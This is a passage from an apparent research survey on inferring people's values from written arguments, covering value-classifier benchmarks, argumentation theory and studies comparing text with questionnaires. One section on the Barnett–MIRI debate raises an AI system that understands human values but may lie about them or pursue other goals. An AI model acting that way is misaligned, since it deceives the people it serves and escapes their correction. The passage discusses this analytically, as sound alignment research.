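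The rest of the drop comes almost entirely from false positives. The system's recall was 0.62 on the Nahj al-Balagha, the same as on the main test, and 0.57 on the Times, but its precision fell from 0.51 to 0.23 and 0.16, respectively. By the same rough calculation, it wrongly assigned a given category to about 16% of the religious arguments that lacked it and 26% of the newspaper ones. It assigned nearly four categories to the average religious argument.

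One explanation is that these texts appeal to fewer values, and that a program trained on crowdworkers' arguments predicts too many. Another is that the labels were held to a stricter standard. The expert who reviewed disagreements among the annotators concentrated on these two sources, and may have removed labels that would have been kept in the main collection. The Chinese arguments kept their labels from the 2022 collection, which predates this review, and 81% of them have more than one category. The same expert could test these explanations by reviewing a random sample of the IBM arguments. If the number of labels fell there too, stricter labeling would explain part of the apparent failure on new sources.

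If the program's only problem is that it assigns too many labels, a higher cut-off should help. The winning team's other version, which used a cut-off of 0.32 instead of 0.26, did slightly better on both sources, scoring 0.36 and 0.26. But the gain is too small to prove much, and that version was also trained on slightly more data.

### Translation, unfamiliar cultures and the form of an argument

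Most systems did worst on the Times editorials, which involved no translation and little cultural distance, since American journalists wrote them in English and American annotators labelled them. Scores on the Chinese arguments were close to those on the main test, even though these arguments were machine-translated and came from a society that the annotators may have known little about. Most systems also did better on the Nahj al-Balagha than on the Times, although it is more than a thousand years old and reached the annotators through both Farsi and English.

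The form of the arguments fits the results better. Conclusions in the IBM dataset average between five and six words and usually propose a policy, while those from the Times average 20 words. One Times conclusion calls something a sharp departure from how courts have long treated state powers during epidemics, and its premise is that courts used to uphold those powers when epidemics threatened white Americans and people with political influence. This is a claim about legal history, so the annotators' question ("Why is that good?") hardly applies to it. Schroter and colleagues acknowledge that their system learned from a very specific argument structure and that its scores on the extra tests raise doubts about its robustness.

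The researchers had already rephrased the Chinese answers as short premises and conclusions, which made them similar in form to the IBM dataset the model was trained on. We therefore can't tell from the good scores how well it would do on the original posts.

Annotators who don't know a culture well can make a model seem to transfer to it better than it does. The same pool of Americans labelled both the training arguments and the Chinese ones, so a model that has learned their habits can match their labels even where they misread the text. Measuring how often this happens would require labels from Chinese readers.

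### What eighty arguments can settle

A single DeBERTa model scored 0.37 on the Times, where the winning ensemble of twelve models scored 0.25. Schroter and colleagues ask whether smaller systems might be more robust. The results on the religious texts don't support this idea, since the systems with one, three and twelve models scored similarly there, at 0.35, 0.33 and 0.34.

The result on the Times could easily be luck. Three of the 20 categories don't occur in its 80 arguments, and six others, including "Hedonism" and "Universalism: nature", occur in exactly one argument each. Each of the 17 remaining categories counts equally in macro F1, so one argument can determine a seventeenth of the result. Suppose the winning system missed the only argument in each of two such categories, and an improved version found both without any false positives in those categories. Precision and recall would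 both rise by 2/17, or about 0.12, and F1 would go from 0.25 to about 0.40. That gain is larger than the difference between the ensemble and the single model.

The competition's results also show this instability. Kiesel and colleagues calculated the score of a hypothetical system that uses the best submission for each category. It beats the best real system by only 0.03 on the main test, but by 0.08 on the Nahj al-Balagha and 0.13 on the Times. Some submissions may have been better suited to certain categories, but picking the best of many results also raises the score most when each result depends on only a few arguments.

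The general drop is well supported because it appears in every system, but the rankings on the Times are not a good reason to choose one model over another.

### Tweets labelled with moral foundations

Larger collections exist for a different list of moral concerns. Moral foundations theory, developed by social and cultural psychologists, has five foundations, each with a virtue and a vice: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and purity and degradation. The Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus contains 35,108 English tweets labeled with these ten virtues and vices. Its seven parts cover All Lives Matter, Black Lives Matter, the Baltimore protests, the 2016 US presidential election, the MeToo movement, Hurricane Sandy and hate speech.

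Liscio, Dondera and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-Domain Classification of Moral Values*, treated each part as a separate domain. They trained BERT in several ways and compared its macro F1 on the domain they had set aside, averaged over all seven:

| Training data | Macro F1 on the new domain |
|---|---|
| None (every tweet counts as non-moral) | 0.06 |
| The six other domains | 0.45 |
| The new domain only | 0.47 |
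| The six other domains, then the new one | 0.54 |

A model trained on six other domains did almost as well on a new domain as a model trained on that domain. But it had about six times as many training tweets, so the comparison doesn't show that tweets from other domains are as useful as tweets from the same one. The gap was also wider (0.65 against 0.73) on micro F1, which gives common labels more weight. When the researchers trained on one domain and tested on the other six, macro F1 was only 0.31.

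The mistakes were also worse on an unfamiliar domain. Several annotators had labelled each tweet, so Liscio and colleagues could check whether any of them agreed with the model when it was wrong. No annotator supported about 20% of the errors made by the model trained on the new domain, compared with 40% for the model trained on the other six. Two classifiers can have similar F1 scores even if one errs mostly in debatable cases and the other makes mistakes that no annotator made.

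After training on the six other domains, BERT needed only a tenth of the new domain's tweets, roughly 500, to match a model trained from scratch on nine tenths of them. But training it on most of the new domain lowered its score on the original six from 0.66 to 0.55. A researcher who adapts a value classifier to newspapers should therefore keep the old version for other texts.

All of these tweets are in English and about American topics, so the study tests a change of subject within one genre and one country. This may be why the losses are smaller than those on the Times.

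### Words that change their moral meaning

In *What does a Text Classifier Learn about Morality?*, Liscio, Araque and colleagues (2023) used the same tweets to find which words classifiers rely on. Their method, Tomea, estimates how much each word moves a classifier towards a moral label by comparing its predictions with and without the word. It adds up each word's effects over all tweets in a domain and expresses the total in standard deviations from the average word.

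Some words indicate the same value across topics. "Equality" is a strong sign of fairness in both the All Lives Matter tweets (21.9) and the Black Lives Matter tweets (27.7). Other words vary. "Treason" is a strong sign of betrayal in the Black Lives Matter tweets (24.6) but a weak one in the All Lives Matter tweets (2.6), and "looting" indicates harm in the All Lives Matter tweets but cheating in the tweets about the election. A classifier that correctly learned to associate "looting" with harm from its training data would assign the wrong label if it applied that association to the election tweets.

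These scores describe what classifiers do, not what the words mean to people, and Liscio and colleagues warn that their examples might change with more data. They also combined the differences between word scores into a single distance for each pair of domains. Classifiers trained on one domain tended to do worse on the other when the distance was greater (rank correlation −0.79). But the formula makes domains look closer when they share more words. If the typical difference per word stays the same, doubling the shared words cuts the distance by about 29%. Some of the correlation may therefore reflect shared vocabulary rather than shared moral meaning.

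In *Learning to Adapt Domain Shifts of Moral Values via Instance Weighting*, Huang, Wormley and Cohen (2022) distinguish changes in the moral values that people express from changes in their language. If appeals to health become more common during a pandemic but their wording stays the same, a new classification cut-off may be enough. But the classifier needs new labelled examples if people start using a word such as "looting" to express a different concern.

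### Why shared labels do not imply shared priorities

The tests give some support to a common vocabulary of values. Classifiers trained on American arguments beat the baseline on African, Chinese, Indian and medieval Islamic ones, so at least some of the signs of an appeal to health or fairness carry over. Annotators also submitted 48 descriptions of values that seemed to be missing, such as "be modern", and Kiesel and colleagues could fit most of them into the existing list. But the annotators were American and made these suggestions mostly about American arguments, so they could have missed a value that matters in China and has no good English name.

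Successful transfer across cultures does not show that they rank values alike. If people in two countries appealed to both privacy and safety when they argued about surveillance, but nearly everyone put privacy first in one country and safety first in the other, a perfect classifier would still have an F1 of 1.0 in both, because F1 only measures whether it recognises the appeals. Schwartz's theory says that people across cultures recognise the same values but may rank them differently, so successful transfer fits the theory whether or not the rankings are similar.

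Label frequencies are weak evidence of what each culture prioritizes, because the choice of topics could produce the differences between them. "Have a stable society" applies to 42% of the African arguments and 23% of the American ones, and "Have freedom of thought" applies to 12% of the American arguments and none of the Chinese. But the African arguments cover only 23 conclusions and the Chinese ones 12, and several of the Chinese arguments are about overtime. Even a large and balanced sample would only show how often people appeal to a value, not how highly they rank it.

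Kiesel and colleagues linked 41 of their 54 values to the World Values Survey, which has asked people in 51 territories about their priorities. Researchers could make a better comparison by using these links to check whether the values common in a region's arguments are also the ones its people rate highly. They would need arguments on the same questions from each region, labelled by readers who live there. The ValuesML collection comes closer to this because it has a separate team of annotators for each language, but differences between its countries could come from differences between the teams.

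## What could be inferred from arguments in principle

Better annotators, models and test sets could remove many of the errors described in the previous sections. So suppose that a perfect classifier correctly identifies the values invoked in any argument, in any language. Whether its output would reveal what people value depends on how people come to write their arguments.

### The same text from different writers

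What someone writes depends on at least three things: what they value, what they are trying to achieve, and whom they are addressing. Any of these people could have written that many cultures include whaling:

| Writer | Cares most about | Aim | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villager in a whaling community | Custom | To say what they think | A public hearing |
| Consultant to a whaling company | The fee | To stop the ban | Politicians who respect custom |
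| Conservationist | Species | To rehearse the other side before a debate | Colleagues |
| Crowdworker | Unknown | To finish a paid task | The client |

The perfect classifier would answer "Tradition" for all four, and it would be right each time because they all invoke the same value. In terms of probability,

$$P(\text{values} \mid \text{text}) \propto P(\text{values}) \sum_{\text{aim, audience}} P(\text{text} \mid \text{values, aim, audience}) \, P(\text{aim, audience} \mid \text{values}).$$

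The classifier describes the text perfectly but supplies none of the probabilities on the right. Someone has to get those from elsewhere.

An argument can be better evidence about the audience than about the writer. Kiesel and colleagues point out that people who make an argument want the audience to connect it with its values. If a politician who is good at winning votes keeps appealing to tradition, the voters probably care about tradition, whether or not the politician does.

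### How much one argument reveals

Suppose that everyone ranks either custom above species or species above custom, and that the first group opposes a whaling ban while the second supports it. A share $s$ of writers argue for their own side, and the rest pick a side at random. Someone who ranks custom higher then writes against the ban with probability $s + (1-s)/2 = (1+s)/2$. For someone with the opposite ranking, the probability is $(1-s)/2$. One argument against the ban therefore favours the ranking that puts custom first by

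$$\frac{(1+s)/2}{(1-s)/2} = \frac{1+s}{1-s}.$$

| Share who argue their own side | Strength of one argument | Probability that the writer ranks custom higher, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.6 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 0.9 | 19 to 1 | 95% |

Starting from even odds is generous. If only 30% of people rank custom higher, an argument with a strength of 4 to 1 turns odds of 3 to 7 into 12 to 7, or a probability of 63%.

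The IBM crowdworkers wrote for both sides, so $s = 0$ for them, and the side an argument takes is no evidence about its writer. Their choice of reasons might still reveal a little about them, since a person who cares about custom may think of it sooner when looking for arguments against a ban.

More text from the same person doesn't always help. Suppose $s$ is 0.6 and someone writes five arguments, all against the ban. If each argument had a separate 60% chance of being sincere, the five would favour custom by $4^5$, or 1,024 to 1. If instead 40% of writers are never sincere and pick a side at random each time, the five arguments favour custom by 49 to 1. If those writers pick a side once and stick to it, as a consultant does after taking on a client, the odds stay at 4 to 1 however many arguments the person writes.

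Averaging over many people has a different problem. If a share $t$ of them rank custom higher, the share of arguments against the ban will be

$$q = s\,t + \frac{1-s}{2}.$$

Anyone who knows $s$ can solve this for $t$, unless $s$ is 0. But only $q$ can be estimated from the arguments alone. If 38% of them oppose the ban, perhaps everyone argues their own side and 38% of people rank custom higher. The result would be the same if 60% argued their own side and 30% ranked custom higher, or if 24% argued their own side and nobody ranked custom higher. With a larger corpus, the estimate of $q$ would be more precise, but it would still fit all three explanations.

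### Why the audience matters

A writer can hold a sincere view on the ban and still choose a reason to suit the audience. Suppose some opponents of the ban care about custom and others about jobs. A share $k$ of them give their own reason, and the rest give whichever reason they expect the audience to prefer.

At a meeting of village elders who care about custom, every opponent who cares about custom will mention it, and so will a share $1-k$ of those who care about jobs. Someone who cares about custom is therefore $1/(1-k)$ times as likely to mention it as someone who cares about jobs, or 2.5 times as likely if $k$ is 0.6. At a trade union meeting, where jobs are the popular reason, only people who care about custom will mention it, so in this simple model an appeal to custom is conclusive evidence that the speaker cares about it. Real speakers misjudge their audiences, so the evidence would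 never be quite conclusive, but people reveal more about themselves when they give a reason their listeners won't like.

A corpus for studying the values people hold should therefore record each argument's intended audience. Without that information, even a perfect classifier can't distinguish the speech to the elders from the one to the union.

### What value-based argumentation leaves open

Kiesel and colleagues describe their work as a first step towards automatically applying, on a large scale, theories of how values and their ranking settle a dispute. The computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon worked out such a theory in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (2003). He started from a theory by Phan Minh Dung in which a dispute is a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. Dung's theory identifies the positions people can defend, but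 often gives no reason to choose between them.

Bench-Capon added a set of values, a function *val* that gives each argument the value it promotes, and a set of audiences, each with its own ranking of the values. An argument $A$ defeats an argument $B$ for an audience if

1. $A$ attacks $B$, and
2. the audience does not prefer $val(B)$ to $val(A)$.

An attack succeeds unless the audience prefers the attacked argument's value to the attacker's. To find out what an audience should accept, one deletes the attacks that fail, accepts every argument no longer under attack, discards the arguments that these defeat, and repeats. This gives a single answer as long as no cycle of attacks consists entirely of arguments with the same value.

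In the whaling dispute, the argument about endangered species and the one about whaling cultures attack each other. For an audience that prefers nature to tradition, the cultural argument's attack fails, so the audience accepts the argument for the ban. An audience with the opposite preference accepts the cultural argument. If an audience has no preference between the values, both attacks succeed and it can defend either position. The two sides can disagree without disputing any fact or making a mistake in logic. *Value-based Argumentation*, a later review, traces part of this approach to the philosopher John Searle, who argued that even fully rational people can disagree.

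Value labels supply the set of values and the function *val*, and the stance of each argument gives a rough idea of which arguments attack each other. Neither gives the ranking of the values, which decides the outcome. With 20 value categories there are 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, possible rankings without ties, and a "Tradition" label on one argument doesn't rule out any of them.

The real labels also fit the framework imperfectly, because Bench-Capon gives each argument only one value, while the cultural argument has two, "Tradition" and "Conformity: interpersonal". *Preference-based Argumentation: Arguments Supporting Multiple Values* extends his theory to arguments with several values. An audience might rank nature above tradition or conformity alone, but below the two together, so a ranking of single values may not settle whether an attack succeeds.

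### Which reactions reveal a ranking

Bench-Capon notes that people may reveal their rankings as they argue. His main example shows that only some of their answers do this. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own and takes some from the house of Carla, another diabetic. The arguments are:

- **A (life):** Hal may use someone else's property to save his life.
- **B (property):** It is wrong to infringe property rights. This attacks A.
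- **C (property):** If Hal compensates Carla, he hasn't infringed her rights. This attacks B.
- **D (life):** Hal should be allowed to take the insulin even if he is too poor to pay, because nobody should die of poverty. This attacks C.

People who put life first accept A because the attack by B fails. People who put property first also accept A, because for them C survives the attack by D and defeats B. Everyone should therefore agree that Hal may take the insulin, so we can't infer how people rank life and property from their agreement. We can infer it from whether they think he has to pay, because only those who put property first accept C.

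Similarly, someone in the whaling dispute might argue that communities can keep their whaling ceremonies without killing whales. This argument also appeals to tradition, so it defeats the cultural argument for every audience. Support for the ban would then no longer show that a person ranks nature above tradition.

Beliefs about facts complicate things further. Bench-Capon treats fact as a value that everyone ranks highest, since preferring a value to a fact would be wishful thinking. If whales are plentiful, the argument about endangered species fails for everyone. But people may disagree about whether they are plentiful:

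| Ranking | Believes whales are endangered | Believes whales are plentiful |
|---|---|---|
| Nature above tradition | Supports the ban | Opposes the ban |
| Tradition above nature | Opposes the ban | Opposes the ban |

A sincere supporter of the ban must rank nature higher, whereas a sincere opponent could be in any of the other three cells. If all four cells are equally common, opposition favours tradition by only 2 to 1. The formula $(1+s)/(1-s)$ is therefore too optimistic about arguments against the ban, because it assumes that everyone's position follows from their ranking. If $s$ is 0.6 and a fifth of the people who put species first think whales are plentiful, the 4 to 1 falls to

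$$\frac{0.8}{0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.2} = 2.5.$$

*Computing Preferences in Abstract Argumentation* (Mahesar, Oren and Vasconcelos, 2018) presents an algorithm that takes a set of arguments without internal conflict and lists every set of preferences that could explain why someone accepts them. *Preference Elicitation in Assumption-Based Argumentation* (Mahesar, Oren and Vasconcelos, 2020) does something similar for the assumptions behind conclusions. These preferences are between arguments or assumptions, so inferring values would take a further step. The algorithms also start from what a person accepts, while a corpus contains only what people wrote.

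It would be useful to label concessions too. Someone who writes that whaling does threaten a species, but that a people's customs matter more, has compared two values directly. The annotators' question doesn't cover the value that a speaker gives up, so a second question could be added about it. Even with these labels, no method can guarantee finding a person's complete ranking of 20 categories with fewer than 62 yes-or-no comparisons, since log₂(20!) is about 61. Few people write that many arguments with explicit concessions, so it is more realistic to look for their ranking of two or three values in a particular dispute.

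### Why behaviour alone does not fix preferences

Inferring values from what people do, instead of trusting what they write, has a similar problem, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed for inverse reinforcement learning in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner $p$, which turns those scores into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The resulting behaviour is the policy $\pi = p(R)$. An observer sees $\pi$ and needs to know something about $p$ to work out $R$.

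Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the policy. Someone who orders whale meat whenever a restaurant offers it may like it and choose what they like, hate it and reliably choose what they hate, or have no preferences and simply behave this way. All three explanations predict the same orders from every menu, so watching the person for longer won't show which is right. Armstrong and Mindermann in fact assume that the observer already knows the whole policy.

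Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't work either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. If a planner and a reward function explain the behaviour, so does the pair in which both have the opposite sign, and the program for that pair is hardly any longer. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish what someone wants from the exact opposite.

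Some absurd explanations are very short. One assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to anything else. Every explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the person's policy, and this one contains little more. A realistic explanation would also have to describe the person's biases in detail, including why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

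Some of these claims are better established than others. The first theorem is proved. The results about simplicity hold for a "reasonable" programming language, a term with no agreed definition. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that realistic explanations are much longer than the absurd ones, and they support this with informal arguments. The problem of opposite signs doesn't depend on that conjecture.

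People infer what others want every day, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore don't consider such inference hopeless, but conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these "normative assumptions", and say that no amount of observation can supply them.

### What carries over to arguments

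Writing an argument is a kind of behaviour, so the first theorem applies to it with little change. A rule that turns a person's values into text replaces the planner. For any values and any text, some rule would produce that text from those values, such as "write whatever the client wants". The problem of opposite signs also has a counterpart, since an honest writer who puts custom first and a perfect contrarian who puts species first would write the same things about whaling. The perfect classifier doesn't help because it only improves the observation of behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann already assume to be perfect.

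Asking writers whether they mean what they say doesn't avoid the problem, since their answers are also text. Armstrong and Mindermann raise a related objection to relying on people's own view of how rational they are, because that view can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

The result about simplicity probably applies here too, since a rule that produces exactly the observed text needs no values. But Armstrong and Mindermann worked with policies and reward functions, so extending their argument to language would take some care.

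In practice, the problem seems easier to handle for arguments. Perfect contrarians hardly exist, and nobody needs a theory of rationality to ignore them. Consultants, debaters and paid writers do exist, but how common they are is partly an empirical question. Three assumptions would do most of the work:

- **Sincerity.** A known share of writers argue for the side they believe in.
- **Audience.** It is known whom the writers were addressing and what they expected to persuade those people.
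- **Beliefs.** It is known what the writers believed about the relevant facts.

A researcher could estimate the share of sincere writers by privately asking some writers how they rank the two values. If 80% had argued for the side that fits their ranking, then $(1+s)/2 = 0.8$ and $s = 0.6$. This assumes that people are honest in private and know their own values, which the experiments in the next section examine. The estimate would also apply only to similar settings. For example, an estimate from an anonymous consultation would be a poor guide to parliamentary speeches, where party discipline affects which side people take.

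### Whether reasons are better evidence than choices

One view, contrary to the case so far, is that arguments can be better evidence than behaviour of what people value, because choices also reflect weakness and habit. Someone may eat whale meat at a festival every year because their family does, and still argue sincerely for a ban. Their argument is a better guide than their behaviour to what they would endorse on reflection.

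This view goes against common practice. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* examined 94 papers on value alignment and found that most rely heavily on preferences instead of defining values. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) reports that philosophers increasingly see problems with treating values and preferences as equivalent.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case, arguing that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. A preference alone leaves out the reason behind it, as in de Font-Reaulx's flu vaccine example. Concepts such as honesty, beauty and health contain more information than a preference does, because they both describe and evaluate.

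Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also consider the objection that the reasons people give may not cause their actions, since some psychologists think people mostly find their reasons afterwards. They reply that such reasons can still *justify* an action, which is enough if the goal is to build AI systems that act on justified grounds. This is a good reply for people whose reasons are sincere, but it doesn't help with the consultant, whose reason may be a good justification that plays no part in what the consultant would endorse.

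They propose modeling a decision in three stages. A person *evaluates* the options by several separate standards, *commensurates* the results by weighing them against each other, and then *decides*. For a vote on whaling, the first stage might find that a ban is good for species but bad for custom, and the second would determine which matters more in this case. Value labels are mainly informative about the first stage, since they show which standards people apply to a question, while value priorities belong to the second.

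That stage may also not produce a complete ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country where one risks severe poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom. A person may prefer neither option without finding them equally good. The paper cites experiments that found such gaps in people's preferences. Some people may therefore have no full ranking to recover. Bench-Capon's framework can represent such a gap as an audience that finds both sides of the dispute defensible, but an algorithm that always returns a full ranking would output a preference the person doesn't have.

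Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also propose getting around Armstrong and Mindermann's result by assuming that people make good use of limited time and attention. This makes perverse explanations unlikely, such as that a person always picks what they hate. The assumption gives more weight to decisions that people made after longer deliberation. Written arguments don't necessarily deserve that extra weight as evidence of their writers' values, because a speechwriter can deliberate for a week about what will persuade the audience. Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered a version of the assumption, in which biases are good solutions to problems in our ancestors' environment. They thought it extremely difficult to apply, and objected that it treats what evolution selected for as if it were what we value.

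Arguments are better evidence than choices if they are wrong less often. Suppose that a person's choices match the ranking they would endorse 70% of the time. One choice then favours that ranking by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3 to 1. An argument in the simple model matches the ranking with probability $(1+s)/2$, so it is better evidence than a choice only if $s$ is above 0.4. Habit mainly distorts choices and the audience mainly distorts arguments, so a researcher who has access to both should use both. If the errors are independent, an argument at $s = 0.6$ and a choice that agrees with it together favour the ranking they support by about 9 to 1.

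Text has a clearer advantage for learning what value concepts mean. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that language models may pick up much of the meaning of words such as "helpful" from human writing, whereas decisions alone could leave it unclear. Their paper sets out a research agenda and doesn't claim to settle the matter, but this suggestion fits the corpora well. Sincerity matters much less for learning what concepts mean, and the consultant's argument is still a good example of an appeal to tradition.

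### From understanding values to acting on them

Even if all of this succeeds and a model knows which values people invoke and how they rank them, it may not act on those values.

In 2023, this question led to a long dispute about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley that has long argued that aligning advanced AI is very hard. Matthew Barnett's post *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* separates three achievements:

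1. An AI system understands human values.
2. People have an explicit function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would.
3. An AI system cares about what that function measures and acts accordingly.

The second, which Barnett calls the value identification problem, goes beyond the first because a system that understands human values might lie about them or stay silent. He argues that MIRI's researchers used to present this problem as hard, and that GPT-4 showed it to be easier than they had thought. In one of their stories, a person wishes for their mother to get out of a burning building, and a genie grants the wish by throwing her out. GPT-4, by contrast, usually did what people meant and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. Barnett says he is not claiming that GPT-4 cares about human values.

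MIRI's defenders replied that its argument had always been about the third achievement. They said the complexity of human values matters because all of it has to get into the system's goals, which is a different task from getting it into the system's knowledge. They also expected knowledge to come more easily, because training tends to correct false beliefs, which cause bad predictions. Nothing automatically corrects wrong goals, because a system that has them can predict just as well as one with the right goals.

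One response is that complexity can't be the main obstacle if a system can already describe the right goals when someone asks. The difficulty would then be that training may give the system other goals. Some critics also doubt that human-level judgement is good enough, because a function that agrees with ordinary people about ordinary outcomes may misjudge the strange outcomes a very powerful system could bring about. Barnett considers it unreasonable to demand more than human-level judgement, and thinks MIRI's earlier writing didn't demand it.

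Part of the dispute is about what MIRI's researchers meant years ago, which has little bearing on value labels. Both sides accept that a system can describe human values accurately without pursuing them. The evidence from GPT-4 consisted of its answers and its behaviour on everyday requests, which could support claims about the second achievement much more easily than claims about the third.

A perfect classifier of invoked values would not even reach the second. It could detect that one side of the whaling dispute appeals to nature and the other to tradition, but not whether a ban would be good, because that depends on how much each value matters. Someone could also use it for purposes that have nothing to do with serving people's values. Kiesel and colleagues list, as one possible application, generating arguments to suit an audience's values. A whaling company could use such a system to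 find out which customers respect tradition and which care about health, and send each group a different advertisement. The system would need to model the customers' values accurately, but its purpose would still be to sell whale meat. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether training on value labels changes what a model itself does.

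## Whether people hold the values they argue from

In the previous section's model of sincerity, what we can infer about a writer from an argument depends on how many writers argue for the side they believe in. To check whether people hold the values they invoke, researchers need independent information about the writers, such as questionnaire answers, but most studies of values in text have only the text.

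### Readers and authors

Even if many readers agree that a post appeals to security, their agreement doesn't show whether its writer values security.

In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) measured agreement between readers but did not ask the writers about their own values. Two people read each of 1,000 short Russian texts and chose whichever of Schwartz's ten values stood out most. They agreed on 62% of the texts. The best of 21 language models matched the reference labels 86% of the time, but those labels came from two other models. The researchers kept only texts on which those two models agreed, so the texts were probably easier than average.

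In *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities*, Borenstein, Arora and colleagues (2024) had three people rank Reddit posts by how closely the posts related to a value. The average rank correlation was 0.63 between the readers and 0.51 between their combined ranking and that of the study's value-detection model. The study also shows why mentioning a value is poor evidence of holding it. The atheism forum and a forum where people ask priests questions are both among those where tradition comes up most. Borenstein and colleagues therefore trained a second model to judge whether a post favours or opposes the value, and it reached an F1 of 0.72. Its judgments are more informative than detecting mentions alone, but readers still supplied the correct answers.

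### Essays and status updates compared with questionnaires

Boyd, Wilson and colleagues (2015), in *Values in Words*, asked writers about their own values. They had 767 people on MTurk write for at least six minutes about the values that guide their lives, and for at least another six about what they had done in the past week. The same people also completed the Schwartz Value Survey.

Software then grouped words that tended to occur together in the values essays into 16 themes, such as faith, work and honesty. Some themes matched the questionnaire sensibly, with people who used more religious words rating tradition higher. But the links were much weaker than one would expect from two measures of the same thing, and most explained only a few per cent of the differences between people. One participant used words about work more than four times as often as the average writer, but gave achievement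 almost exactly the same rating as their own average across all values.

Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues (2020), in *Development and validation of the Personal Values Dictionary*, started from Schwartz's theory instead. Their dictionary assigns 1,068 words to his ten values, and a program counts how often a writer uses the words for each. Both "safe" and "dangerous" count towards security, on the assumption that people mention what matters to them in good and bad contexts alike. They tested the dictionary on the status updates of Facebook users who had taken the questionnaire, and on Boyd and colleagues' essays. The two sets of essay results are therefore not independent.

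Ponizovskiy and colleagues also summarise earlier comparisons by three teams, led by Chen (2014), Mukta (2016) and Gou (2014). These teams used a different Schwartz questionnaire, in which respondents read descriptions of people and say how similar each person is to them.

| Study | Writers | Text | Match with the writers' own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ponizovskiy and colleagues | 767 MTurk workers | Essays on values and activities | Correlations of 0.12 to 0.31 for seven of ten values |
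| Ponizovskiy and colleagues | 1,339 Facebook users | Status updates | Correlations of 0.10 to 0.16 for six of ten values |
| Chen and colleagues | 799 Reddit users | 1,000 latest contributions | 14% to 18% of variance explained |
| Mukta and colleagues | 567 Facebook users | Status updates | 13% to 21% of variance explained |
| Gou and colleagues | 256 Twitter users | 200 latest tweets | Overall coefficient of 0.026 |

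Suppose we pick two writers at random and guess that the one who mentions a value more also rates it higher. If both scores follow a bell curve, the guess will be right about 60% of the time at a correlation of 0.31 and 55% at 0.16, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

The results of Chen and Mukta look better, since 14% to 21% of variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37 to 0.46. However, their models combined many word categories, and a model with many inputs can fit some of the differences between people by chance. With 60 categories and no test on new people, chance alone would explain about 8% of the variance among 799 writers and 11% among 567. Their advantage over the dictionary may therefore be smaller than it looks.

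### Why the match is weak

Part of the reason is noise. Among 1,235 bloggers who wrote in two successive years, the dictionary's relative scores for the same person correlated at only 0.32 on average. A measure that agrees so little with itself can't agree closely with anything else. The standard correction is

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\text{reliability of text score} \times \text{reliability of questionnaire}}}.$$

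If the Facebook scores are as unstable as the blog scores and the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.7, an observed correlation of 0.16 becomes 0.16/√(0.32 × 0.7), or about 0.34. This is a rough estimate, because some bloggers may really have changed. But it suggests that a low correlation doesn't necessarily mean people are insincere.

Noise can't explain everything, though. In both the essays and the Facebook posts, references to power, security and conformity did not correlate with the writers' own ratings of those values. References to power and security correlated most strongly with valuing self-direction. In the essays, references to benevolence correlated more strongly with valuing conformity than benevolence. Ponizovskiy and colleagues suggest that people who care about fitting in write about kindness because others approve of it, while only independent-minded people are willing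 to write about power. If so, a program could correctly detect an appeal to benevolence and still be wrong about what the writer values.

Ponizovskiy and colleagues also compared each person's ranking of the ten values in text with their ranking in the questionnaire. The average correlation was 0.41 for the essays and 0.33 for Facebook. Much of this correlation arises because people rank the values similarly, so guessing the average ranking for everyone would also do fairly well. After removing that shared part, the correlations fell to 0.20 and 0.10. An earlier study found a correlation of 0.66 on the same kind of measure when someone close to the person filled in the questionnaire for them. Friends and partners therefore know a good deal about a person's values that these word counts miss.

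Ponizovskiy and colleagues argue that even weak correlations can be useful for comparing large groups. This works if the errors cancel out, but some errors affect whole groups in the same way. In US party manifestos from 1960 to 2016, Republicans referred to self-direction more than Democrats, although surveys tend to link self-direction with the political left. The researchers suggest that individual freedom is itself a tradition that Republicans want to preserve. Borenstein and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Havaldar and others that found no correlation between values in geolocated tweets and survey data.

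None of these studies shows how well the labels on arguments match their writers' values. The essay writers were describing their own values, which should make the match closer than in a debate, and most Facebook posts don't argue for anything. *EAVIT* (2025) is closer in form because it applies a system trained on the argument collection to short opinions on 20 social topics. But GPT-4 wrote those opinions, using a real person's survey answers and instructions to imitate someone with those values. The simulated writers were set up to express the values they were assigned, so the experiment tests whether another program can recover them. *AI and My Values* (2026) takes both the text and the survey answers from real people, who chatted casually with a language model and completed a 57-item Schwartz questionnaire. But casual chat differs from a dispute, where people want to win.

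### Value profiles of Reddit users

If value labels reveal what people care about, people with different value profiles should disagree more often. Van der Meer, Jonker and colleagues tested this in *Do Differences in Values Influence Disagreements in Online Discussions?* (2023), using 11.4 million comments by about 19,000 Reddit users. They trained BERT partly on the 2022 argument collection and used it to build each user's profile by counting how often the user mentioned each of the ten values. They then compared the profiles of pairs of users who agreed with those of pairs who disagreed, using an existing dataset that records whether one user's reply agreed with the other's post.

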